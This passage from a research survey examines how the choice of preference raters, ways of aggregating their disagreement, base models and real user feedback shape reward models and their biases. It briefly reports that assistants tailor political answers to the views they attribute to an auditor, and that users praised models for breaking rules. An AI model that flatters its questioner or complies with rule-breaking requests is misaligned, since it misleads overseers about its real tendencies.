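A small difference between groups can still matter when a comparison is close. If 52% of women but 48% of men prefer answer A, a reward model fitted to the women's labels ranks A first, and one fitted to the men's ranks B first. Heavy training can amplify either narrow lead. How often this happens depends on how many comparisons are that close.

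An older study, *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024), also found reliable effects but little practical difference. It asked 1,000 crowdworkers whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep another that differed only in the social group it mentioned. The comments were often toxic. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for workers whose education had ended with high school as for those with a bachelor's degree. The workers' gender and race had no statistically detectable effect on their personal opinions.

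Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that predict the judgment, on each group's answers. If groups had clearly distinct views, each classifier should have predicted its own group best. This happened for only two of nine groups, White raters and people under 38. Classifiers trained on women's answers predicted women's judgments with 62.0% accuracy, and those trained on men's answers predicted them with 62.7% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%. Statistical tests still showed differences between classifiers trained on different genders, races and age groups.

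The researchers trained these classifiers on people's guesses about what the average American would say, because they had too few of people's own opinions to train on. That may have made differences between groups less clear. The comment pairs were also contentious, which made the task hard for the small language model the researchers used.

Lerner and colleagues also had the group classifiers vote on each judgment, with equal weight for every group. For eight of the nine groups, the vote was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on everybody. They suggest that equal weight helped underrepresented people, but a vote among several classifiers is often more accurate than a single classifier regardless of how the groups are chosen. A vote among classifiers trained on random groups would have shown how much of the gain came from representation.

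### What demographic categories miss

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well a person's background predicts their judgments. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, a number identifying the rater, or both.

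Demographic information improved the predictions for raters who appeared in the training data. The identification number helped much more, and adding demographics to it brought no substantial further gain. For new raters, demographics made almost no difference. If the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge politeness, it should have been able to apply this to older women it had not seen before.

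To find out what the model had learned, the researchers compared raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with raters whose combination was very common. The gains from demographics were largest for the unique raters, and there was no consistent gain for the others. The model had mostly used the traits to identify individual raters. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those facts identify her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

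Demographics can be more informative than this. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, built a model that chooses specialized subnetworks for each prediction based on the text and the rater's identity and demographics. On a dataset of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity by 17,172 people, it beat every competing model for every demographic group. On the safety dataset, where traits predicted little, an ordinary language model did better.

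These results conflict less than they seem to, because the model that Xu and colleagues built also learned individual raters' habits, so its success can't be credited to demographics alone. In four of their five datasets, between 85% and 92% of the raters appeared in both the training and test data. The fifth, a toxicity dataset, is the best evidence that demographics have some value, because only 40% of its raters overlapped. In PluriHarms, recorded traits explained only a small share of the variation. Together, these findings suggest that demographics help in some tasks but leave most individual differences unexplained.

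This limits what a developer can achieve by recruiting a more diverse group of raters. Their labels can correct an average that leans toward one group, but to predict which reply a particular job applicant would want, the model would need her past choices or a description of her situation. The work on predicting text ratings also provides little direct evidence about comparisons between two helpful answers, where taste in length or format may have even less to do with age or race.

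### Representative panels and model rankings

Kirk and colleagues designed the PRISM dataset so that researchers could answer such questions. They recruited people born in 75 countries, including samples intended to match the US and UK populations, and gave them no guidelines about what makes a good answer. They asked each person for two conversations about personal values, two about controversial subjects and two about anything. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

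Participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings of the importance of its values varied widely and averaged 54. Shared priorities such as factuality, fluency and helpfulness may be one reason why replacing the raters changes a trained model only moderately.

The PRISM paper includes case studies on whether different people start different conversations, whether they prefer different models, and how the choice of raters affects welfare. People's backgrounds somewhat influenced the topics they discussed, though every topic attracted a wide range of people. The choice of raters also changed which model ranked first.

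This does not necessarily mean that the groups had different tastes. Each conversation had a single rater, so a group could rank a model lower because its members asked harder questions. The samples were also small. Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening message, so each model received at most about 1,500 opening scores, and a group with a tenth of the participants would have given it about 150. With so few scores, the rankings of similar models can easily change by chance.

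A much larger study makes it less likely that such changes are all due to chance. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected conversations with 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK. Preferences differed more by age than by any other recorded trait, and some models' ranks shifted substantially between age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still the clear overall winner, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the top model.

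In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the PRISM data to test whether training on different raters would produce a different model. A change in ranking doesn't show that it would. They chose a panel of 145 raters by sortition, the random selection under quotas that organizers use for citizens' assemblies. The panel approximately matched US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Sana, Wu and Wells trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on the panel's labels and others on different selections.

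GPT-5.2 evaluated the models against a 75-clause set of principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. It wrote 3,000 questions based on the clauses and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed the clauses.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Approximate passes through the data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel chosen by sortition | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
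| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
| Everyone, weighted to match US adults | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |

The panel's model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time, with a tenth as many comparisons. This looks like strong support for representative panels, but the third row is a reason for doubt. Sana and colleagues weighted each rater by the chance that the lottery would select them, and they proved that

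average loss over all possible panels = (1/145) × sum over raters of (chance of selection × the rater's average loss)

The weighted model minimizes the right-hand side. If representativeness explained the panel's success, weighting everyone should have done about as well. But the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, from 50.6% to 53.4%, excludes an even split, so this is another reliable but small effect. Part of it may not come from demographics, because the weighting also stopped people who had made more comparisons from having more influence.

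Repetition could explain much of the rest. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the smallest dataset was trained on each comparison about 20 times, and the model trained on everyone only twice. Sana and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the two models with small datasets did better simply because their weights changed more. They shortened those models' training until the weights had moved about as far as the other models' had. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only a little, which is evidence against that explanation, but the shorter training did not equalize the repetition.

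The panel was also a single draw from the lottery, and only 56 of its 145 members were based in the US. The most informative test would include a model trained on 145 raters picked without quotas, which the main comparison lacks. Until someone runs that test, the 52.0% is a better estimate than the 61.8% of the value of demographic balance in this dataset.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Developers can also choose raters by their knowledge. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair of answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with graduate degrees in the relevant subject.

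In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the rest one pair chose a tie while the other picked a winner. Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum because these comparisons are probably easier than average.

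But some opposite verdicts would occur even if expertise made no difference. Suppose all raters came from one population that split 84 to 16 on every comparison. When two pairs of raters were each unanimous, they would contradict each other 6.8% of the time. The two experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all comparisons, counting ties as a separate verdict. Expertise may well affect labels, but the 9.2% combines any such effect with ordinary disagreement among raters. Labels from two more crowdworkers per comparison would have provided a baseline.

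Experts and crowdworkers nevertheless ranked the six models behind the answers in the same order. Jha shows why this is weak reassurance. Switching from one group to the other changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and the difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If these differences follow a bell curve, then

chance that two models trade places = chance that a standard normal variable exceeds (gap between them / 2.6)

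Two models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance of changing places. For models more than about 4.3 points apart, the chance is below 5%. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one changes place is 86%, and with twenty it is almost 100%. The same applies to shifts between age groups. If many models are close together, a change of several ranks may reflect a small change in approval.

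Jha argues that differences between raters affect reward models more than rankings because reward models learn from individual comparisons, but did not train one. Whether this is right depends on how consistently experts and crowdworkers differ. Scattered disagreements would largely cancel out over thousands of training comparisons, as they do in rankings. But if experts consistently punish false statements that crowdworkers miss, a reward model trained on the experts' labels would learn something different from one trained on the crowdworkers'. The share of opposite verdicts could be the same in both cases.

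Where answers can be right or wrong, there is some reason to pay for expert raters. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best labels can improve them. A lawyer is more likely than a crowdworker to notice that an answer cites a repealed law, but her law degree doesn't help her judge how long an answer a particular client wants to read.

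Jha also found that three open-weight AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Sana and colleagues used these judges, but the result shows that replacing human evaluators with an AI model does not make an experiment neutral between groups of raters.

### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

When several people rate the same answer, a developer must decide how to combine their ratings. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of doing this on their toxicity data. The label counts below are approximations based on the size of the dataset before the researchers paired answers for DPO.

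| Treatment of the ratings | Labels left | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full consensus | 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that filtering it out weakens training. The last row is poor evidence for this, because the consensus filter removed about 85% of the answers, and a model trained on 260 labels chosen at random might have done just as badly. The filter counted raters as disagreeing even if one chose "agree" and another "strongly agree". Three people picking points on the scale at random would disagree 96% of the time by this standard.

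Majority voting also had little chance to work. About three raters scored each answer on a five-point scale, so there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This would explain why the majority rating did barely better than a single rater's. With ten raters per answer, the result could have been different.

The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more reliable because both methods leave the same number of labels. Suppose two people strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and a third agrees that it is. The majority rating is 1, the same as for an answer that nobody found toxic, while the average rounds to 2. Averaging therefore reflects some of the third person's objection, and it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating did. This supports the narrower conclusion that developers lose useful information when they replace several graded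 ratings with the most common one.

The results for scale length have a similar explanation. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, by 0.225 with three points and by 0.198 with two. But all the raters had used the five-point scale. The researchers merged its points afterward to make the shorter scales, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The experiment shows that toxicity fell less when the researchers discarded detail the raters had provided. It didn't test whether people give better labels when they have five options instead of two.

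All these comparisons measure success by lower toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. A model can become less toxic by becoming blander, so users wouldn't necessarily prefer the method that scores best.

An older experiment kept the amount of data constant. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization. The first contained the comparisons on which raters agreed most, and the second those on which they agreed least. The third had a spread of agreement levels similar to the original data, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and measured how well its scores correlated with experts' ratings of news summaries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reward model ranked the summaries exactly as the experts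 did.

| Agreement in the training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels was also the most accurate at predicting new human choices. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that high-agreement comparisons tend to include an obviously bad summary, so a model trained on them alone may learn only superficial signs of quality.

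The advantage of a deliberate spread over the other mixtures is uncertain. Gooding and Mansoor report that the random set had nearly the same distribution of agreement, yet its correlation for factual consistency was 0.69 instead of 0.35. Such a large gap between two similar sets suggests that the choice of individual comparisons matters a lot when there are only 2,000 of them. The poor result for the lowest-agreement set is more convincing, because the model trained on it came last on all four qualities and learned more slowly. This result is also expected, since a nearly even split provides little information about which answer people prefer.

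The highest-agreement set did far better here than the consensus filter did in the toxicity experiment, which suggests that much of the filter's harm came from discarding data. A developer who can collect only 2,000 comparisons should therefore avoid using mostly near-ties, but has little reason to require unanimity.

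## Audits of finished reward models

Most public reward models come without a record of who gave the labels, so researchers audit the finished model instead of retraining on different groups' labels. They check which answers it scores highly and whose opinions those answers resemble. Anyone who can run the model can do this, but tracing the result back to the raters is much harder because labels are only one influence on a reward model's scores.

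### Turning scores into opinions

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used questions from opinion surveys. One of them asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The reward model receives the question, the list of options and one option as the answer, and returns a score. Elle repeated this for every option and turned the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

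share of an option = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all options

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The shares stand in for the model's opinion, and the survey answers of a social group provide a second set of shares to compare them with:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of shares / largest possible distance)

An alignment of 1 is a perfect match. For ordered options, the distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the shares would have to move along the scale for one set to match the other. For unordered options, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores how far apart the options are.

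Suppose a reward model gives "definitely", "probably", "probably not" and "definitely not" scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The model's shares are then 13%, 37%, 37% and 13%. In group B, 5% of people choose each extreme and 45% choose each middle option. The running totals after the first three options are 13%, 50% and 87% for the model, and 5%, 50% and 95% for the group. The gaps between these totals add up to about 0.17, and the largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, so the alignment is 1 − 0.17/3, or 0.94. The table also includes group A, which splits evenly across the four options, and shows the effect of scaling all the scores up or down.

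| Scores | Shares | Alignment with group A | Alignment with group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 22%, 28%, 28%, 22% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 13%, 37%, 37%, 13% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0%, 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The model ranks the options identically in all three rows, yet it matches group A better in the first row and group B better in the others. This is a practical problem because different reward models use very different scales. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared scores for sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. The average gap was about 27 points for one model and 0.002 for another. The formula would turn the first gap into a share of practically 100% for one version and the second into a nearly even split. Alignment therefore depends partly on how widely a model spreads its scores,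 regardless of which options it favors.

### Seven older models and sixty groups

Elle audited seven open reward models with up to 13 billion parameters. The main source of survey data was OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's US surveys and the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income and religion. Elle also used the PRISM conversations.

Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver model to 0.930 for the larger of two models built on Pythia. It varied much more between reward models than between social groups. The PRISM figures are hard to interpret, however, because each conversation had only one rater. If that person's favorite answer counted as 100% of opinion, an alignment of 0.93 would require the reward model to give the favorite a share of about 99%. Reward models predict people's choices far less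 accurately than that, and Elle's paper doesn't explain how it built the distributions.

The order of the groups varied less across models than the level of alignment did. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The orderings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and almost unrelated for citizens and non-citizens (0.05). On PRISM, the correlations for individual traits were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with low incomes also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly.

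Elle interprets the stable order as a shared social bias. This may be right, but the first row of the table suggests a more mundane explanation. If several models gave all the options similar scores, they would all align best with whichever groups were most evenly divided. They would then rank the groups in the same order even without a shared social bias. People with extreme political views probably cluster on particular answers more than other people do, which would explain their low rank. A baseline that scores every option equally would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't include one.

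Beaver's results on stereotype tests also make it doubtful that its scores for survey answers reflect anything like an opinion. In one question from a dataset called BBQ, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown", unless the text adds that one of them confessed. Beaver never gave "unknown" the highest score. When the text settled the answer and Elle removed the "unknown" option, Beaver picked the right person only 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

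Stronger models also favored stereotypes. UltraRM did well on BBQ, but on StereoSet, where the model picks the next sentence after a short description of someone, it usually preferred the stereotyped one. For example, when a man is described as an Arab from the Middle East, the options are "He is a pacifist", a sentence calling him a terrorist, and an irrelevant remark about a dog. Beaver and two other models chose all three kinds of sentence about equally often, so their apparent neutrality partly reflects a failure to follow the text.

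Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female", or by telling the model to answer as that person would. The effect sizes were small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the description.

### What newer audits find

Elle ran these tests between March and November 2024, mostly on models released in 2023. Newer audits often record only which of two answers scores higher, which avoids the problem of scale.

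*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two Skywork reward models and four general language models acting as judges. GPT-4o wrote pairs of replies to questions from PRISM, and the two replies in each pair took opposite sides of an item in the World Values Survey. Without any information about the user, all six models favored replies that treated God as unimportant and showed little national pride. They disagreed about abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. On average they leaned toward secular values and self-expression, the same combination that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in most assistants' answers. Only 29% of the survey's respondents share that combination, while 41% have the opposite one, traditional values and a concern for security.

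This result is hard to reconcile with Elle's finding that reward models align best with less educated Southerners. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, and a forced choice between two replies can't reward a model for being undecided. The forced choice has its own weakness, because GPT-4o may write better secular replies than religious ones.

Steering also worked better in this audit. When Ghate and colleagues supplied a user's full profile, the best model's accuracy at picking the reply that suited the user rose from 42% to about 75%. The profile contained around 200 statements about the user's values and four about preferred style, which is far more informative than a person's sex or income. Irrelevant details still lowered accuracy, which exceeded 99% when the prompt included only the relevant ones. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched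 the user's preferred style, all six models tended to favor the style match. A devout user who likes short answers might therefore get a short secular answer instead of a longer religious one.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez audited 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models, and examined five strong ones closely. They found that an overall bias score can hide biases in opposite directions. On StereoSet, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model chose the sentence that went against the stereotype 49% of the time, which looks neutral. But the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for occupation, 57% for race and 60% for religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite.

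A reward model that did well on one bias test could do badly on another. ArmoRM showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns, yet of the five models it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt. InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, but in only about 13% after Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text. Elle had found that the order of a model's scores was robust to changes in format, but had checked this on only one survey question.

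An audit prompt may also hint at who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that assistants' answers to political questions partly reflect the views they attribute to the person asking. It recommends varying the asker's identity and reporting how the results change. The study tested assistants, but reward models also read the prompt before scoring an answer, so the same precaution makes sense for them.

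### What comes from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it begins with the associations that model learned from its training text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found signs that these associations survive reward training. Reward models with higher scores on a standard benchmark were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but this relationship disappeared among models from the same base family.

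Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied the base model's influence more directly. They had ten leading reward models score many one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the answers came from a psychological dictionary of agency, which covers individual goals with words like "success" and "skills". Others came from its counterpart for communion, which covers relationships with words like "love" and "friends".

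Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Google's Gemma, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing ever. The difference was moderate. On average, even Llama-based models had more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3) among their ten highest-ranked words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

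The Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference before anyone turned them into reward models, even in the versions trained only to predict text. Earlier preference training of these models therefore can't fully explain the difference, although it could have added to it.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical labels and training settings. With about 77,000 labels from Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed only during about the first third of training. In further runs, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 labels from another collection. The gap shrank with more labels and largely closed at around 100,000.

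Training on 100,000 labels is not always enough to close the gap between base models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more toward communion than Gemma did, and its gap with Llama persisted at 106,000 labels. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between Llama- and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 labels. That team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values. The method's contribution can't be determined without a version trained on the same labels by the ordinary method.

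Training on preference labels probably does little to move the scores for "freedom" and "love" because few labels bear on the choice between them. Raters who compare recipes or corrections to a job application letter rarely have to make that choice.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and the team tracked training mainly with the "greatest thing ever" question. It's not clear how much a preference for the word "freedom" would change the score of a long reply about a letter. But *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the base model also affects how reward models rank full-length answers. The team had eight language models answer 977 prompts, then checked which answers different reward models ranked highest. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and for Tülu, the Allen Institute's own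 model.

The lean was slight but statistically significant. Differences in quality can't explain it, because every reward model should have ranked Llama's answers higher if they were simply better. The lean also appeared with both label collections the team used for training. The labels had an effect too. Reward models trained on the Tülu collection, which included answers from Tülu itself, scored Tülu's answers higher than those trained on Skywork's collection did.

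The choice of base model mattered even more when Malik and colleagues used the reward models in RLHF. They started with a version of Tülu that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reasonably good reward models built on Tülu, with labels for the same kinds of prompts, raised the average to about 60. Reward models built on Llama's chat version scored higher on the reward model benchmark, but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. These tests mostly measure skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so they don't show whether the assistant's values changed. Pretraining can affect the finished assistant through the reward model and also through the assistant's own starting model, because RLHF penalizes departures from that model and so preserves some of its tendencies.

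### Tracing a preference to the raters

An audit can establish that a reward model favors secular replies, at least for the prompts tested, but not from the scores alone that secular raters are responsible. Christian and colleagues got different values from the same labels by changing the base model. A model's resemblance to a social group also doesn't show that members of that group gave the labels. The people in Pew's surveys played no part in training the models that Elle audited.

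Some preference labels came from AI models instead of people. The Tülu collection consists of about 270,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Starling and UltraRM, two of Elle's seven models, learned at least partly from AI feedback, and InternLM2-7B learned from both human and machine-made labels. A bias in these models could come from the AI judge, its training, or the people who wrote its instructions.

To isolate the raters' effect on a reward model, a researcher has to change the raters and hold everything else fixed. Suppose two panels judge the same pairs of replies, and a developer trains a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on each panel's labels. The invented figures below show how often each reward model scores a religious reply above a secular one.

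| Base model | Labels from panel 1 | Labels from panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 30% | 36% |
| Gemma | 44% | 50% |

Changing the panel makes a difference of 6 points, and changing the base model makes a difference of 14. A researcher who audited only the model in the top left corner would find a strong secular lean and might blame panel 1, although the choice of Llama accounts for more of it. The 6-point difference would also need to be compared with results from randomly chosen panels, as in the retraining experiments. Malik and colleagues came closest to this design by crossing base models with label collections, but their two collections differed in prompts and answers as well as in who judged them.

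Auditing a reward model repeatedly during training is a way to learn what the labels contribute with fewer resources. When Christian and colleagues did this with the Skywork labels, the Gemma-based model began scoring "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model changed in the opposite direction, scoring "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. These changes are better evidence about the labels than either model's final scores, because they exclude much of what each model started with. They still reflect both the raters' preferences and the selection of answers the raters saw.

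Developers could also give the raters the survey used to test the reward model. If the raters' answers were more religious than those of the model trained on their labels, their personal beliefs would be an unlikely explanation for the model's secular lean. None of these audits made that comparison, and outside researchers usually can't, because they don't know who the raters were.

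## What deployed systems show about real users and their votes

Most audits and retraining experiments use requests that researchers chose. Companies that run assistants also have records of what users ask for and which answers they like. Researchers can use these records to check whether raters judge the kinds of requests users make, and whether users' votes could replace raters' labels.

### What people ask for

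*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The share of messages about paid work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. The number of work messages more than tripled over that year, but other uses grew faster. Most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits, rather than from new users behaving differently. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes later OpenAI data in which work-related use kept falling through December 2025.

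ChatGPT's users have also changed. Among early users whose first names suggest a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names. By early 2026, users with typically feminine names were in the majority, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Preference labels therefore become outdated, because they record judgments about requests made at a particular time.

Practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of ChatGPT's use. A United Nations University summary of the study behind that figure puts practical guidance at about 29% and information seeking at 24%. Writing accounts for about as much as information seeking. A careful rater who doesn't know the user can check the answer to an information request, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, because it is the same for everyone. But practical guidance such as a workout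 plan depends on the user's fitness and goals, which the rater can only guess.

Ouyang and colleagues report that nearly half of the customer requests in InstructGPT's dataset asked for new text and only about 7% asked for a rewrite. On ChatGPT, about two thirds of writing messages ask the assistant to edit, criticize, translate or otherwise work on the user's own text. Raters can say which of two new poems is better, but to judge an edited application letter they would need to know which parts the applicant wanted to keep.

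In another 11% of messages, users express a view or feeling without asking for information or action. It's hard to judge which answer to such a message would be better without knowing who sent it. Messages about relationships and personal reflection make up only 1.9% of the total, but at June 2025 volume that is about 50 million a day.

No single mix of requests would suit every product. About 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, whereas Anthropic found that software development came up in about 40% of Claude.ai conversations in one week of December 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is a share of messages and the second is a share of conversations, which can fall under several topics. The ChatGPT study also excluded business plans, minors and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

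Companies don't publish the requests their current raters see, so outsiders can document this mismatch only for older or public datasets. A company could fix much of it by drawing raters' tasks from recent conversations, though raters would still have to guess why the user asked.

### What a stranger can't see in a conversation

Users' complaints provide some evidence of how much raters have to guess. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected critical feedback from recorded chats, such as corrections and rephrased requests. They had a language model decide whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It judged that 47.9% should and that the rest were personal. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. In one personal case, a user asked for a pasta recipe and only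 later mentioned that it should be vegan. A rater who saw only the first request could easily prefer a recipe with meat. These figures cover only answers that drew a complaint, so they don't measure how often requests in general leave out a personal requirement.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, show how a judge who hasn't seen a user's complaint can go wrong. For conversations in which a user had complained, they had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers, one from the original request alone and one that also took account of the complaint. A reward model preferred the informed answer 19% of the time when it saw only the request, and 48% of the time, still less than half, when it also saw the complaint. A human judge might have guessed the user's intention better than the reward model did.

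Another difference is that raters often compare single answers, while users hold conversations. Liu and colleagues read 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models, and found an average of about five follow-up messages in each. In 30 of them, the user's second message already contained some kind of feedback, so the first answer is often a draft. An assistant that asks the job applicant which employer she is writing to might lose a comparison against one that starts rewriting at once, yet help her reach a better letter sooner.

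Outsiders can disagree about what a conversation shows about a user even when they have read all of it. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model infer lasting facts about users from their chats, then asked three people whether the chats supported each inference. Their agreement was low (kappa 0.31). The most common problem in the doubtful cases was that the model read too much into one request, such as inferring that someone was learning French because they once wanted a translation. In another case, the model took five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter and attributed it to the user.

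In the same study, people judged answers tailored to a user no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases. But the judges were again outsiders, not the users themselves, whom the dataset identifies only by scrambled internet addresses. A user might value a tailored answer for reasons a stranger would miss, or find that it suits them less well than a stranger would think.

People who choose a model for themselves seem to know that general evaluations may not apply to them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models on their own prompts or tasks, and 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

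Itzhak and colleagues then had AI judges compare models from the viewpoint of different users. When the judges took a beginner's viewpoint on standard coding questions, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller OpenAI model only 3% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the questions as a beginner might ask them, GPT-5.1 won 77% of the time, compared with 6% when they reworded the questions neutrally. The way a user asks a question can therefore reverse a ranking, at least when an AI judge stands in for that user.

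None of these studies had users and outside raters judge the same conversations, which would be the direct test. They make it likely that a considerable gap exists but don't measure it.

### Who votes

Users who vote on answers to their own questions don't have to guess at their own circumstances. But voting is optional, and the people who vote are unlikely to be typical. Anthropic points out that users are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad.

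This affects what a thumbs-up rate means. If a share s of users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at rates u and d, then

thumbs-up rate = s × u / (s × u + (1 − s) × d)

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote, the thumbs-up rate is 60%. If satisfied users are twice as likely to vote, the rate is 75%, even though satisfaction is the same. On Claude.ai, the rate rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Better answers may have caused the rise, but so may a change in who votes.

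Users may also rate answers more favorably when they can't check them. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages asking for information or advice got better ratings than messages asking the assistant to produce something. This may be because ChatGPT is better at advice, or because errors in its answers are harder to notice. A user can see at once that a table has the wrong columns, but someone who asks a question usually doesn't know the answer.

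Users also give feedback in words, which researchers can find in chat logs without access to a company's voting data. Liu and colleagues compared logs from WildChat and Chatbot Arena and found that praise was rare in both. In each dataset, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers noticed that users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request.

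Praise indicated different things on the two sites. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were better than average, and users may have been thanking the model for handling a hard task. In the Arena logs, the requests that led to praise were of the lowest quality, and many came from people trying to get the model to break its rules, who encouraged it when it did. Training a model on praise from both sites would therefore reward quite different kinds of behavior.

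### Whether users' feedback improves a model

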